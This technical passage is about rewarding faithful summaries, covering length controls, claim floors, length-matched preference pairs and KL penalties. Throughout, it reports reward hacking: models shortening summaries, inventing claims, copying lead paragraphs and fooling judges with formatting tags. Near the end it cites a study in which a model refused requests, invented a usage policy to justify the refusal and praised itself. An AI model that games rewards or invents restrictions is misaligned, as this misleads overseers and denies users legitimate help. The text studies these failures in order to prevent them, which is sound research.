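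Nie and colleagues use a gate that partly avoids this problem. If the final answer is wrong, every reasoning sentence gets −1, however faithful it is. If the answer is right, each sentence gets its own faithfulness reward. A similar gate for a summarizer could require that a reader of the summary can tell what happened to the bridge, with F1 rewarding the remaining detail.

If precision measures only whether claims are supported, none of the five rules penalizes supported filler. A summary with all five facts and five trivial but true claims would score 1.00 on every rule. If precision also requires each claim to be necessary, as in FORK, the summary's precision falls to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67. Before training, a developer can write these six summaries for a few real documents, score them with the reward code and check that the ranking matches what readers would want.

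## Controlling length

Length controls are a simple way to stop a model from shortening its answers. They require only a count of words, tokens or claims, whereas a coverage reward requires some description of what a summary should contain. A developer can add a length term to the reward, lower the score of texts with too few claims, or choose training pairs in which the better answer isn't the shorter one. None of these controls checks whether the text includes what readers need.

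### A reward for hitting a target length

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model to summarize groups of related documents. In early trials some summaries ran to five times the intended length, so the researchers added this term to the reward:

> length reward = exp(−|L_target − L| / L_target)

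L is the summary's length in tokens, and L_target comes from a small validation set. Counting sentences instead of tokens kept summaries less close to the target. With a target of 100 tokens, the formula gives these rewards:

| Length in tokens | 0 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length reward | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Summaries of 50 and 150 tokens both score 0.61, although the shorter one may have lost half its content while the longer one may only be wordy. The formula also limits the penalty for very short texts. A text can't be more than 100% too short, so even an empty summary scores 0.37. The formula is therefore better suited to the runaway length that Li, Xu and colleagues faced than to the shortening that a faithfulness reward usually causes.

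The protection also depends on the length term's weight. The researchers weighted each reward by the inverse of its standard deviation, then doubled the weight of the content reward. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 for content and 0.20 for length. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are then 0.89 and 0.11. Cutting a summary to half the target length lowers the total reward by 0.39 × 0.11, or about 0.04, and a rise of only 0.05 in the content reward would make up for that.

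The content reward compared topic phrases extracted from the documents with those extracted from the summary. It combined coverage (how closely the summary's topics match each source topic) with precision (how closely the source's topics match each summary topic). On Multi-News, a set of grouped news articles, coverage rose from 0.513 to 0.540 and precision from 0.622 to 0.676. These gains don't show what the length term contributed, because every reinforcement learning run included it.

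Comparing runs that shared the length term but used different content rewards is more informative. When the researchers replaced the topic reward with a model trained on human preferences, coverage was 0.492 and precision 0.583, both lower than before training. Controlling length evidently didn't make the model choose better content. (To save time, the preference model saw topic phrases instead of the full documents, which may have made it a worse judge.)

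In a separate comparison, Li, Xu and colleagues rewarded topic precision without topic coverage. Coverage was 0.534, compared with 0.542 when they rewarded both. This loss is small compared with the drops in content that precision rewards have caused elsewhere, possibly because the length term meant that writing less earned little extra reward. But topic precision measures relevance, not whether the source supports each claim, and topic phrases are too coarse to show that a detail such as a repair cost is missing.

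A summary can also reach the target length by copying. The researchers found that the entailment scorer SummaC-Conv sometimes gave higher scores to summaries that closely followed a document's first paragraph than to the human-written references. A model trained on that scorer and a target length could do well on both by copying the opening and stopping at that length. It could even stop mid-sentence, because a text that breaks off at token 100 gets the full length reward.

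### A minimum number of claims

A minimum number of claims affects only short texts. FActScore measures only precision, so Min and colleagues advise readers to also consider the average number of facts and the share of refusals. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the accompanying software also lowers the score of a text with fewer facts than a threshold called gamma, which is 10 by default.

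The version a published score uses is therefore worth checking. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds the scorer with open models and describes the score as plain precision.

ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, so a floor of ten facts is little more than two sentences. A floor that low can detect a collapse but not a gradual loss of detail. In tests by Min and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna had similar precision, around 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17.4 facts per biography and Vicuna 45.6, both well above the floor.

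Raising the floor creates a different problem when the source is thin. For illustration, suppose a developer multiplies precision by exp(1 − 10/n) whenever a text has n claims and n is below ten. Five supported claims then score 0.37 and eight score 0.78. If the source contains only five facts, the model can raise its score by inventing more:

| Text | Precision | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
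| Five supported claims | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Five supported, two invented | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Five supported, five invented | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five supported, seven invented | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Five supported, five trivial but true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This formula always gives the highest reward for ten claims, however few of them the source supports. Basing the multiplier on supported claims instead of all claims removes the reward for inventing claims, since a false claim then lowers precision without raising the multiplier. Both versions give filler full credit.

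Models that answer from memory face the same pressure on obscure subjects. A minimum of ten claims is easy to meet for a famous politician, but may be impossible to meet for a minor one without making some up.

A reward can also count claims without requiring a minimum number. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a FActScore reward with one that also included the number of claims. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers about Wikipedia topics. Recall@32 is the recall term of F1@K with K = 32.

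| Reward | Precision | Recall@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 64.7% | 47.2% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 56.8% | 61.6% |

Adding the number of claims to the reward more than reversed the loss of recall but erased about two thirds of the gain in precision. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting answers beat the starting model's on LongFact 70.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the FActScore reward alone. The judge's instructions covered comprehensiveness as well as factuality, which favored longer answers, but the result is some evidence that the extra claims weren't all filler.

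### Training pairs of similar length

In preference training, a developer can control length before training starts. A more factual answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model trained to prefer it may learn to give short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built their preference pairs.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, scored them all, and selected the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed ten percentage points, and the chosen answer's length had to be within 10% of the rejected one's. They dropped questions with no qualifying pair, which left about 3,700 pairs from roughly 4,000 questions.

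On average, the trained model made slightly more supported claims than the base model, but it made fewer on LongFact (32.4, down from 36.8) and FAVA (26.6, down from 30.7). The researchers report that matching lengths helped, but they give no results for unmatched pairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

GPT-4o still preferred the base model's answers overall. Its preference was strongest on Factory-Hard, where the trained model won only 30.1% of comparisons despite making 16.4 supported claims per answer, more than twice as many as the base model. Even when matching lengths keeps a model from learning to be brief, the model can still learn to write safer material at the same length.

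Training on preference pairs of equal length can still teach a model to make fewer, broader claims. Suppose one 200-word answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and another of the same length makes 10 broad claims, all supported. Precision is 80% for the detailed answer and 100% for the broad one, so the broad one becomes the preferred example even though it contains six fewer supported claims. A developer could also require the chosen answer to have at least as many supported claims as the rejected one. This would exclude the pair above, but a broad answer could still qualify if it contained enough trivial claims.

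Even with a 10% limit on the difference in length, length can still predict which answer is chosen, for example if the chosen answers are usually 8% shorter. Before training, the developer can check that the chosen answer is the longer one in about half of the pairs.

### Penalties for excess length

Once the reward includes coverage, the usual risk is that responses become too long. In their main method, Li, Wang and colleagues gave each question a checklist of facts. They built it by sampling eight answers from the base model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removing duplicates and unimportant items. The reward includes the share of the checklist that an answer states correctly. During training, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, mainly because of this part of the reward.

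A length penalty is meant to keep that growth in check:

> penalty = 0 up to 850 tokens
>
> penalty = (850 − L) / 1,198 from 850 to 2,048 tokens
>
> penalty = −1 above 2,048 tokens

An answer of 1,449 tokens therefore loses 0.5. Above 850 tokens, each extra token lowers the reward by about 0.0008. The 14-billion-parameter model's checklists averaged 11 facts, and recall had a weight of one quarter in the main version, so including one more fact raised the reward by about 0.023. If the other terms stay the same, adding a fact increases the total reward when it takes fewer than about 27 tokens.

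Answers mostly stayed below the threshold, and the average penalty stayed near zero throughout training. Li, Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with stopping further growth, but the checklist may also have done so, since a model that has covered every item earns no further reward for recall. A run without the penalty would distinguish between the two explanations.

The penalty doesn't prevent omission, because a one-word answer loses as little as an 850-token one. The researchers kept the penalty in place while changing the factual rewards. The truthfulness reward in the table is a form of precision. A model estimates how likely each claim in an answer is to be true, and the reward is the average of those estimates. The last column gives the share of LongFact comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

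| Factual reward | Precision on LongWiki | Recall@32 on LongWiki | Preferred on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, recall fell by almost half. Adding the checklist prevented this loss and kept precision well above the base model's. A developer who trains on precision therefore needs something that discourages short texts. A maximum length becomes useful once another term rewards content.

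### Setting a target for each source

A length target calculated from a validation set is an average, and sources differ too much for one target to suit every source. Human-written summaries average 263 words in Multi-News and 116 words in Multi-XScience, a set of scientific abstracts. Within Multi-News, just over half of the examples have two source articles, but some have as many as nine.

The complete summary of the bridge story uses 38 words to convey five important facts, or about eight words per fact. At that rate, a notice with two important facts needs about 15 words. If the developer set a target of 38 words for both, a good 15-word summary of the notice would receive a length reward of 0.55. The model could raise that reward only by adding up to 23 words of filler or invented details.

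If a list of key facts exists for each source, multiplying the number of facts by a typical number of words per fact gives a more suitable length target. The checklists of Li, Wang and colleagues adapt similarly, because they contain only facts that the base model stated and Wikipedia confirmed. When the model has little knowledge of a question's subject, the list is short, which reduces the pressure to invent facts.

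Without such lists, a developer can have the anchor model summarize each source, delete the claims that a checker rejects, and use the length of what remains as the target. If the anchor's summary of the bridge story has 44 words and six of them report the false lorry collision, the target becomes 38, so the model loses no reward by removing the error. The target still reflects the anchor's omissions, though, and it will be too short if the checker rejects true claims.

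Any such length target is an estimate, so it makes sense to allow some room around it. If the reward stays at its maximum within, say, 20% of the target, the model gains nothing by padding a finished summary by three words. Outside that range, the developer can make the penalty steeper for summaries that are too short than for those that are too long, because the faithfulness reward already favors short ones.

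### Comparing models at the same length

Length also complicates evaluation, since a longer summary has more room for important facts. To separate the effect of length from a change in content, a developer can ask the starting model for summaries as short as the trained model's. Suppose people check both models' summaries against five key facts per article and get these averages:

| Summaries | Words | Key facts conveyed |
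|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 4.0 |
| Before training, with a request for 40 words | 40 | 3.4 |
| After training | 40 | 2.6 |

After training, summaries conveyed 1.4 fewer facts to readers. Length accounts for 0.6 of that loss, because the starting model conveys 0.6 fewer facts when it has to be brief. The other 0.8 comes from choosing less important content or wording it more vaguely, and a length control alone wouldn't recover it. If the trained model had conveyed 3.4 facts, length would have explained the whole loss, and a longer target might have been enough.

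The developer should measure the lengths of the new summaries, because models often miss a length given in a prompt. Comparing only the articles where both models happened to write similar amounts leaves out those where the trained model shortened its summary most. The comparison at natural length still matters, because readers will see the summaries at that length.

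## Keeping the model close to its starting point

A KL penalty depends on how likely the anchor model would have been to write a summary, whereas length controls and coverage rewards depend on what the summary contains. The penalty requires only a copy of the anchor model that can compute probabilities during training, not a list of key facts or a target length. This makes it the easiest counterweight to set up, but it affects omission only indirectly.

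### What each token costs

For every token the trained model writes, the penalty is log(π_trained/π_anchor), where π_trained and π_anchor are the probabilities that the trained model and the anchor model gave that token. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal and 0.69 if training has made the token twice as likely. If training has made the token less likely, the penalty is negative and acts as a bonus.

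The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives its score at the end of the text and a penalty at each token. Roit and colleagues instead added up the token penalties and applied the total to the summary as a whole, which made training more stable.

The end-of-text marker is a token, so the penalty applies to stopping early too. Suppose a summary of the bridge story has reached the end of its first sentence, which reports only the closure. The anchor model would stop there 5% of the time, and training has so far raised this to 50%. Stopping adds log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, to the penalty, and continuing subtracts log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. Before weighting, the penalty is therefore 2.94 lower for continuing than for stopping.

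The entailment reward is higher for stopping. If the scorer gives the short summary an entailment probability of 0.95 and the full one 0.60, the difference in reward is log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46. With α = 0.1, stopping gains 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.41 and loses 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29, so training makes it even more common. With α = 0.2, stopping gains 0.37 and loses 0.59, so training makes it less common.

### The best policy under the penalty

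The process settles where neither choice has an advantage. If r is the reward for a summary, training tries to maximise the average of (1 − α)r − α log(π_trained/π_anchor). The best possible policy gives each summary a probability proportional to:

> anchor probability × exp((1 − α)r/α)

To see why, call this product w and let Z be the sum of w over all possible summaries. Dividing the objective by α and rearranging gives log Z minus the average of log(π_trained/(w/Z)). That average is the KL divergence between the trained model and w/Z, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the trained model's probabilities equal w/Z.

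Many papers write the penalty's weight as β and leave the reward unweighted, in which case β = α/(1 − α). An α of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 0.11, and an α of 0.2 to a β of 0.25.

For the entailment reward, r is the logarithm of the entailment probability P, so the formula becomes anchor probability × P^((1 − α)/α). The exponent is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. The table applies this formula to the two bridge summaries, with anchor probabilities of 0.95 for the full summary and 0.05 for the short one.

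| α | Power of P | Weight of full summary | Weight of short summary | Share of short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.0096 | 0.0315 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.1231 | 0.0407 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5700 | 0.0475 | 8% |

The two summaries are equally likely when α is about 0.135, so a small change in α around that value can determine whether the model usually gives the whole story or only its first sentence.

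This calculation is idealised because it assumes that training reaches the optimum and allows only two summaries, whereas a real model can write many others.

The formula also shows why a value of α from one paper may not suit another reward. If a developer rescales a judge's score from 0–1 to 0–10, the exponent becomes ten times larger, as if β had fallen to a tenth of its value. Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that samples several outputs per prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation before applying the penalty. When eight summaries score almost the same, this division magnifies the small differences between them and makes the penalty relatively weaker.

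### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The penalty protects a detail only if the anchor model reliably includes it. Suppose the anchor leaves the bus diversion out of 45% of its summaries, and the scorer gives an entailment probability of 0.95 to summaries without the diversion and 0.85 to those with it. Under the best policy, 69% of summaries omit the diversion at α = 0.1 and 56% at α = 0.2. A higher α brings the omission rate closer to the anchor's 45% but never below it, however much a commuter needs to know about the diversion.

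The trained model also inherits errors from the anchor. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that under the best policy, two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the anchor model. If the anchor adds the false lorry claim to a third of its summaries and the scorer never detects it, the trained model will still add it to a third of them at any α.

Errors that lower the score can also survive if the penalty is strong. Suppose the scorer gives the lorry version 0.30 and the correct version 0.90. The lorry then appears in 0.6% of summaries at α = 0.2 but in 14% at α = 0.5. A developer who raises α to protect informative details will therefore also keep more invented ones.

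A weak anchor gives less protection against short outputs. If the anchor stopped after the first sentence 20% of the time instead of 5%, 61% of summaries at α = 0.2 would be short, instead of 25%. This would fit Roit and colleagues' suspicion that small anchor models allowed their smallest summarizer to collapse. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how often the anchor stops after one sentence, and how much probability it assigns to stopping there when it continues. If these figures are high, a larger model that uses the same tokens could serve as the anchor.

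### Early studies of over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage of training at which a higher measured reward means a lower true reward. The classic demonstration in summarization is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained summarizers to score well on it. They used the KL penalty both to keep the summarizer trying varied outputs and to keep those outputs similar to the ones the reward model had seen.

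"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested how far summarizers could be optimised against a reward model. It varied the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, people's preference for them fell while the preference predicted by the reward model did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

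Their final reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The trained summarizers wrote longer summaries even with the KL penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect without human judges. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised language models against the smaller ones, the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed this curve:

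> true score = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). But a developer can't use this formula to choose a stopping point in advance, because finding a and b requires true scores.

Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given divergence from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, an effect they compare to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

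They also caution against using KL divergence to compare how far different methods have optimised, because a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. Omission can be such a change. A model that always drops the bus diversion, when its anchor dropped it 45% of the time, adds only log(1/0.45), or 0.80, to the divergence. A model that starts to prefer different synonyms might add 0.05 per token, or 2.0 over a 40-token summary, without losing any content. A low KL value is therefore no evidence that the summaries still include the details.

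Preference training, which has a built-in limit on divergence, shows a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models allowed less divergence also relied more heavily on simple features such as length. A tight limit could therefore lead a model to make the easiest change available, which under a faithfulness reward may be to write less.

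### Recent results with and without the penalty

Several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as one that kept it. The trend applies mainly to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. On these tasks the penalty slows learning, and the reward has fewer mistakes for it to guard against.

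Their own experiments show how much the type of reward matters. They trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model acting as judge. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Before training, the smaller model scored 3.0% and the larger one 37.5%.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
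|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule gave the reward, the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's. When a judge model gave the reward, the larger model became nearly useless without the penalty. The researchers saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. A faithfulness scorer is more like the judge than the rule, because it is a learned model with mistakes that can be exploited. Recipes for mathematics training drop the penalty, but that alone isn't a good reason to drop it when training on a faithfulness reward.

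Gradient regularisation, in the last column, steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often produces such solutions, but they warn that their method could favour a wrong solution if its reward is stable. Their experiments don't test whether brevity is that kind of solution, but it may be, because a short, accurate sentence scores well in many wordings.

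They also tested resets, which replace the anchor with the current model at regular intervals. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. Resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Three of the four models improved substantially, and the fourth hardly changed.

Under a faithfulness reward, however, each reset would make the shortened summaries part of the new anchor. Ackermann and colleagues show that, at the optimum, training for i rounds with resets has the same effect as dividing β by i. In the bridge example at α = 0.2, the share of short summaries would be 25% after the first round, 68% after the second and 93% after the third.

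He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, make a general case for a moving anchor, arguing that a fixed one can keep a model away from good outputs that its starting version rarely produced. When they used a blend of the starting model and the current one as the anchor, the trained model's win rate over the starting model on a helpfulness test rose from 80.9% to 88.4%. A moving anchor might help a summarizer whose starting version seldom writes a complete, accurate summary, but the anchor would also drift towards brevity if the model did.

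Li and colleagues examined how training departs from the ideal formula, using an example small enough to calculate every probability. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. In the starting model, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, that share fell to an average of 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, but rose to an average of 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted for all of them. In the second case, the share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by a large amount in all ten.

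This happens because the problems share the model's parameters, so a trick that is rewarded on one problem becomes more likely on the rest. Problems where the trick fails make it less likely again. If this carries over to summarization, stopping early is a worrying case because it can raise the reward on almost any article, while an invented job title helps on only a few.

In the multiplication example, when each wrong answer worked for only one problem, adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.3 cancelled the improvement in wrong answers and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach.

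Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because they hadn't seen it improve performance. Their models' scores from some training judges kept rising while scores from a stronger judge began to fall. With better training judges, a model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that justified the refusal, and praise its own decision, which also convinced the stronger judge.

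None of these 2026 experiments measures how many supported details a penalty preserves. The most direct evidence is still the earlier comparisons of weaker and stronger penalties by Roit and colleagues and by Chen, Asai and colleagues. Both suggest that the penalty reduces omission, but neither shows that it prevents omission entirely.

### Choosing α and deciding when to stop

No formula gives the right α for a real model, so the developer has to try several values. For each one, the developer can run a retention audit on articles kept out of training, then plot retention against precision to see how much retention is lost with each gain in faithfulness. The invented results below are for a model that started with a precision of 0.70. Two sets of summaries from the model before training shared 92% of their supported claims, so 92% is the highest retention one could expect.

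| α | Precision | Supported claims retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 48% |

Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 raises precision by five points and lowers retention by three. Lowering it again to 0.1 raises precision by another four points but lowers retention by another nineteen. If the developer had decided beforehand to keep at least 85% of supported claims, they would choose 0.2.

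Other settings should stay fixed during the sweep, especially the sampling temperature, or the developer won't know what caused any difference. Repeating the chosen run with a different random seed is also worthwhile, because Li and colleagues' ten runs varied so much.

A sweep can take a lot of computing time. Roit and colleagues' main sweep covered eight values of α at three temperatures, which took 24 runs and 1,088 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies selection methods that can preview the results without any training. In one method, the anchor model writes n outputs and a program picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). Setting λ to (1 − α)/α approximates the best policy for that α. For the entailment reward, the program picks each summary with probability proportional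 to P^9 when α is 0.1, or P^4 when α is 0.2.

A developer can therefore sample summaries once, apply several values of α to the same samples, and audit the summaries the program picks. This preview needs plenty of samples to reveal rare behaviour. If the anchor writes the short bridge summary 5% of the time, 44% of such articles will have no short summary among 16 samples, and 4% will have none among 64. The preview also can't show tricks that emerge only during training, so it can narrow the range of α but not replace the final runs.

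The length of training matters as well as α, because the model usually moves further from its anchor as training continues. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only acted like early stopping. If that were always true, one run with a weak penalty and many saved versions would provide most of the information a sweep does. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions and stopped each run early, models with a penalty still beat those without one at all three sizes, which suggests that the penalty can do more. Trying three or four values of α and saving several versions from each run is a reasonable compromise.

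The reward is a poor signal for when to stop training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and the reward rose continuously even though results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. For a faithfulness reward, the developer can audit each saved version and stop when retention falls below a chosen minimum. For example, if precision rises from 0.88 to 0.91 between steps 12,000 and 16,000 but retention drops from 86% to 78%, and 78% is below the minimum, the developer would keep the version from step 12,000.

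People should read some of the summaries at each audit, because the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study show that a second automatic judge can be fooled too. The final version then needs testing on articles that weren't used to choose α or the stopping point, because the best of many audited versions will look slightly better than it is.

Sometimes no value of α gives both acceptable precision and acceptable retention. Changing α mostly trades one for the other, so the developer then has to change the reward, for example by adding a term for coverage of key facts.
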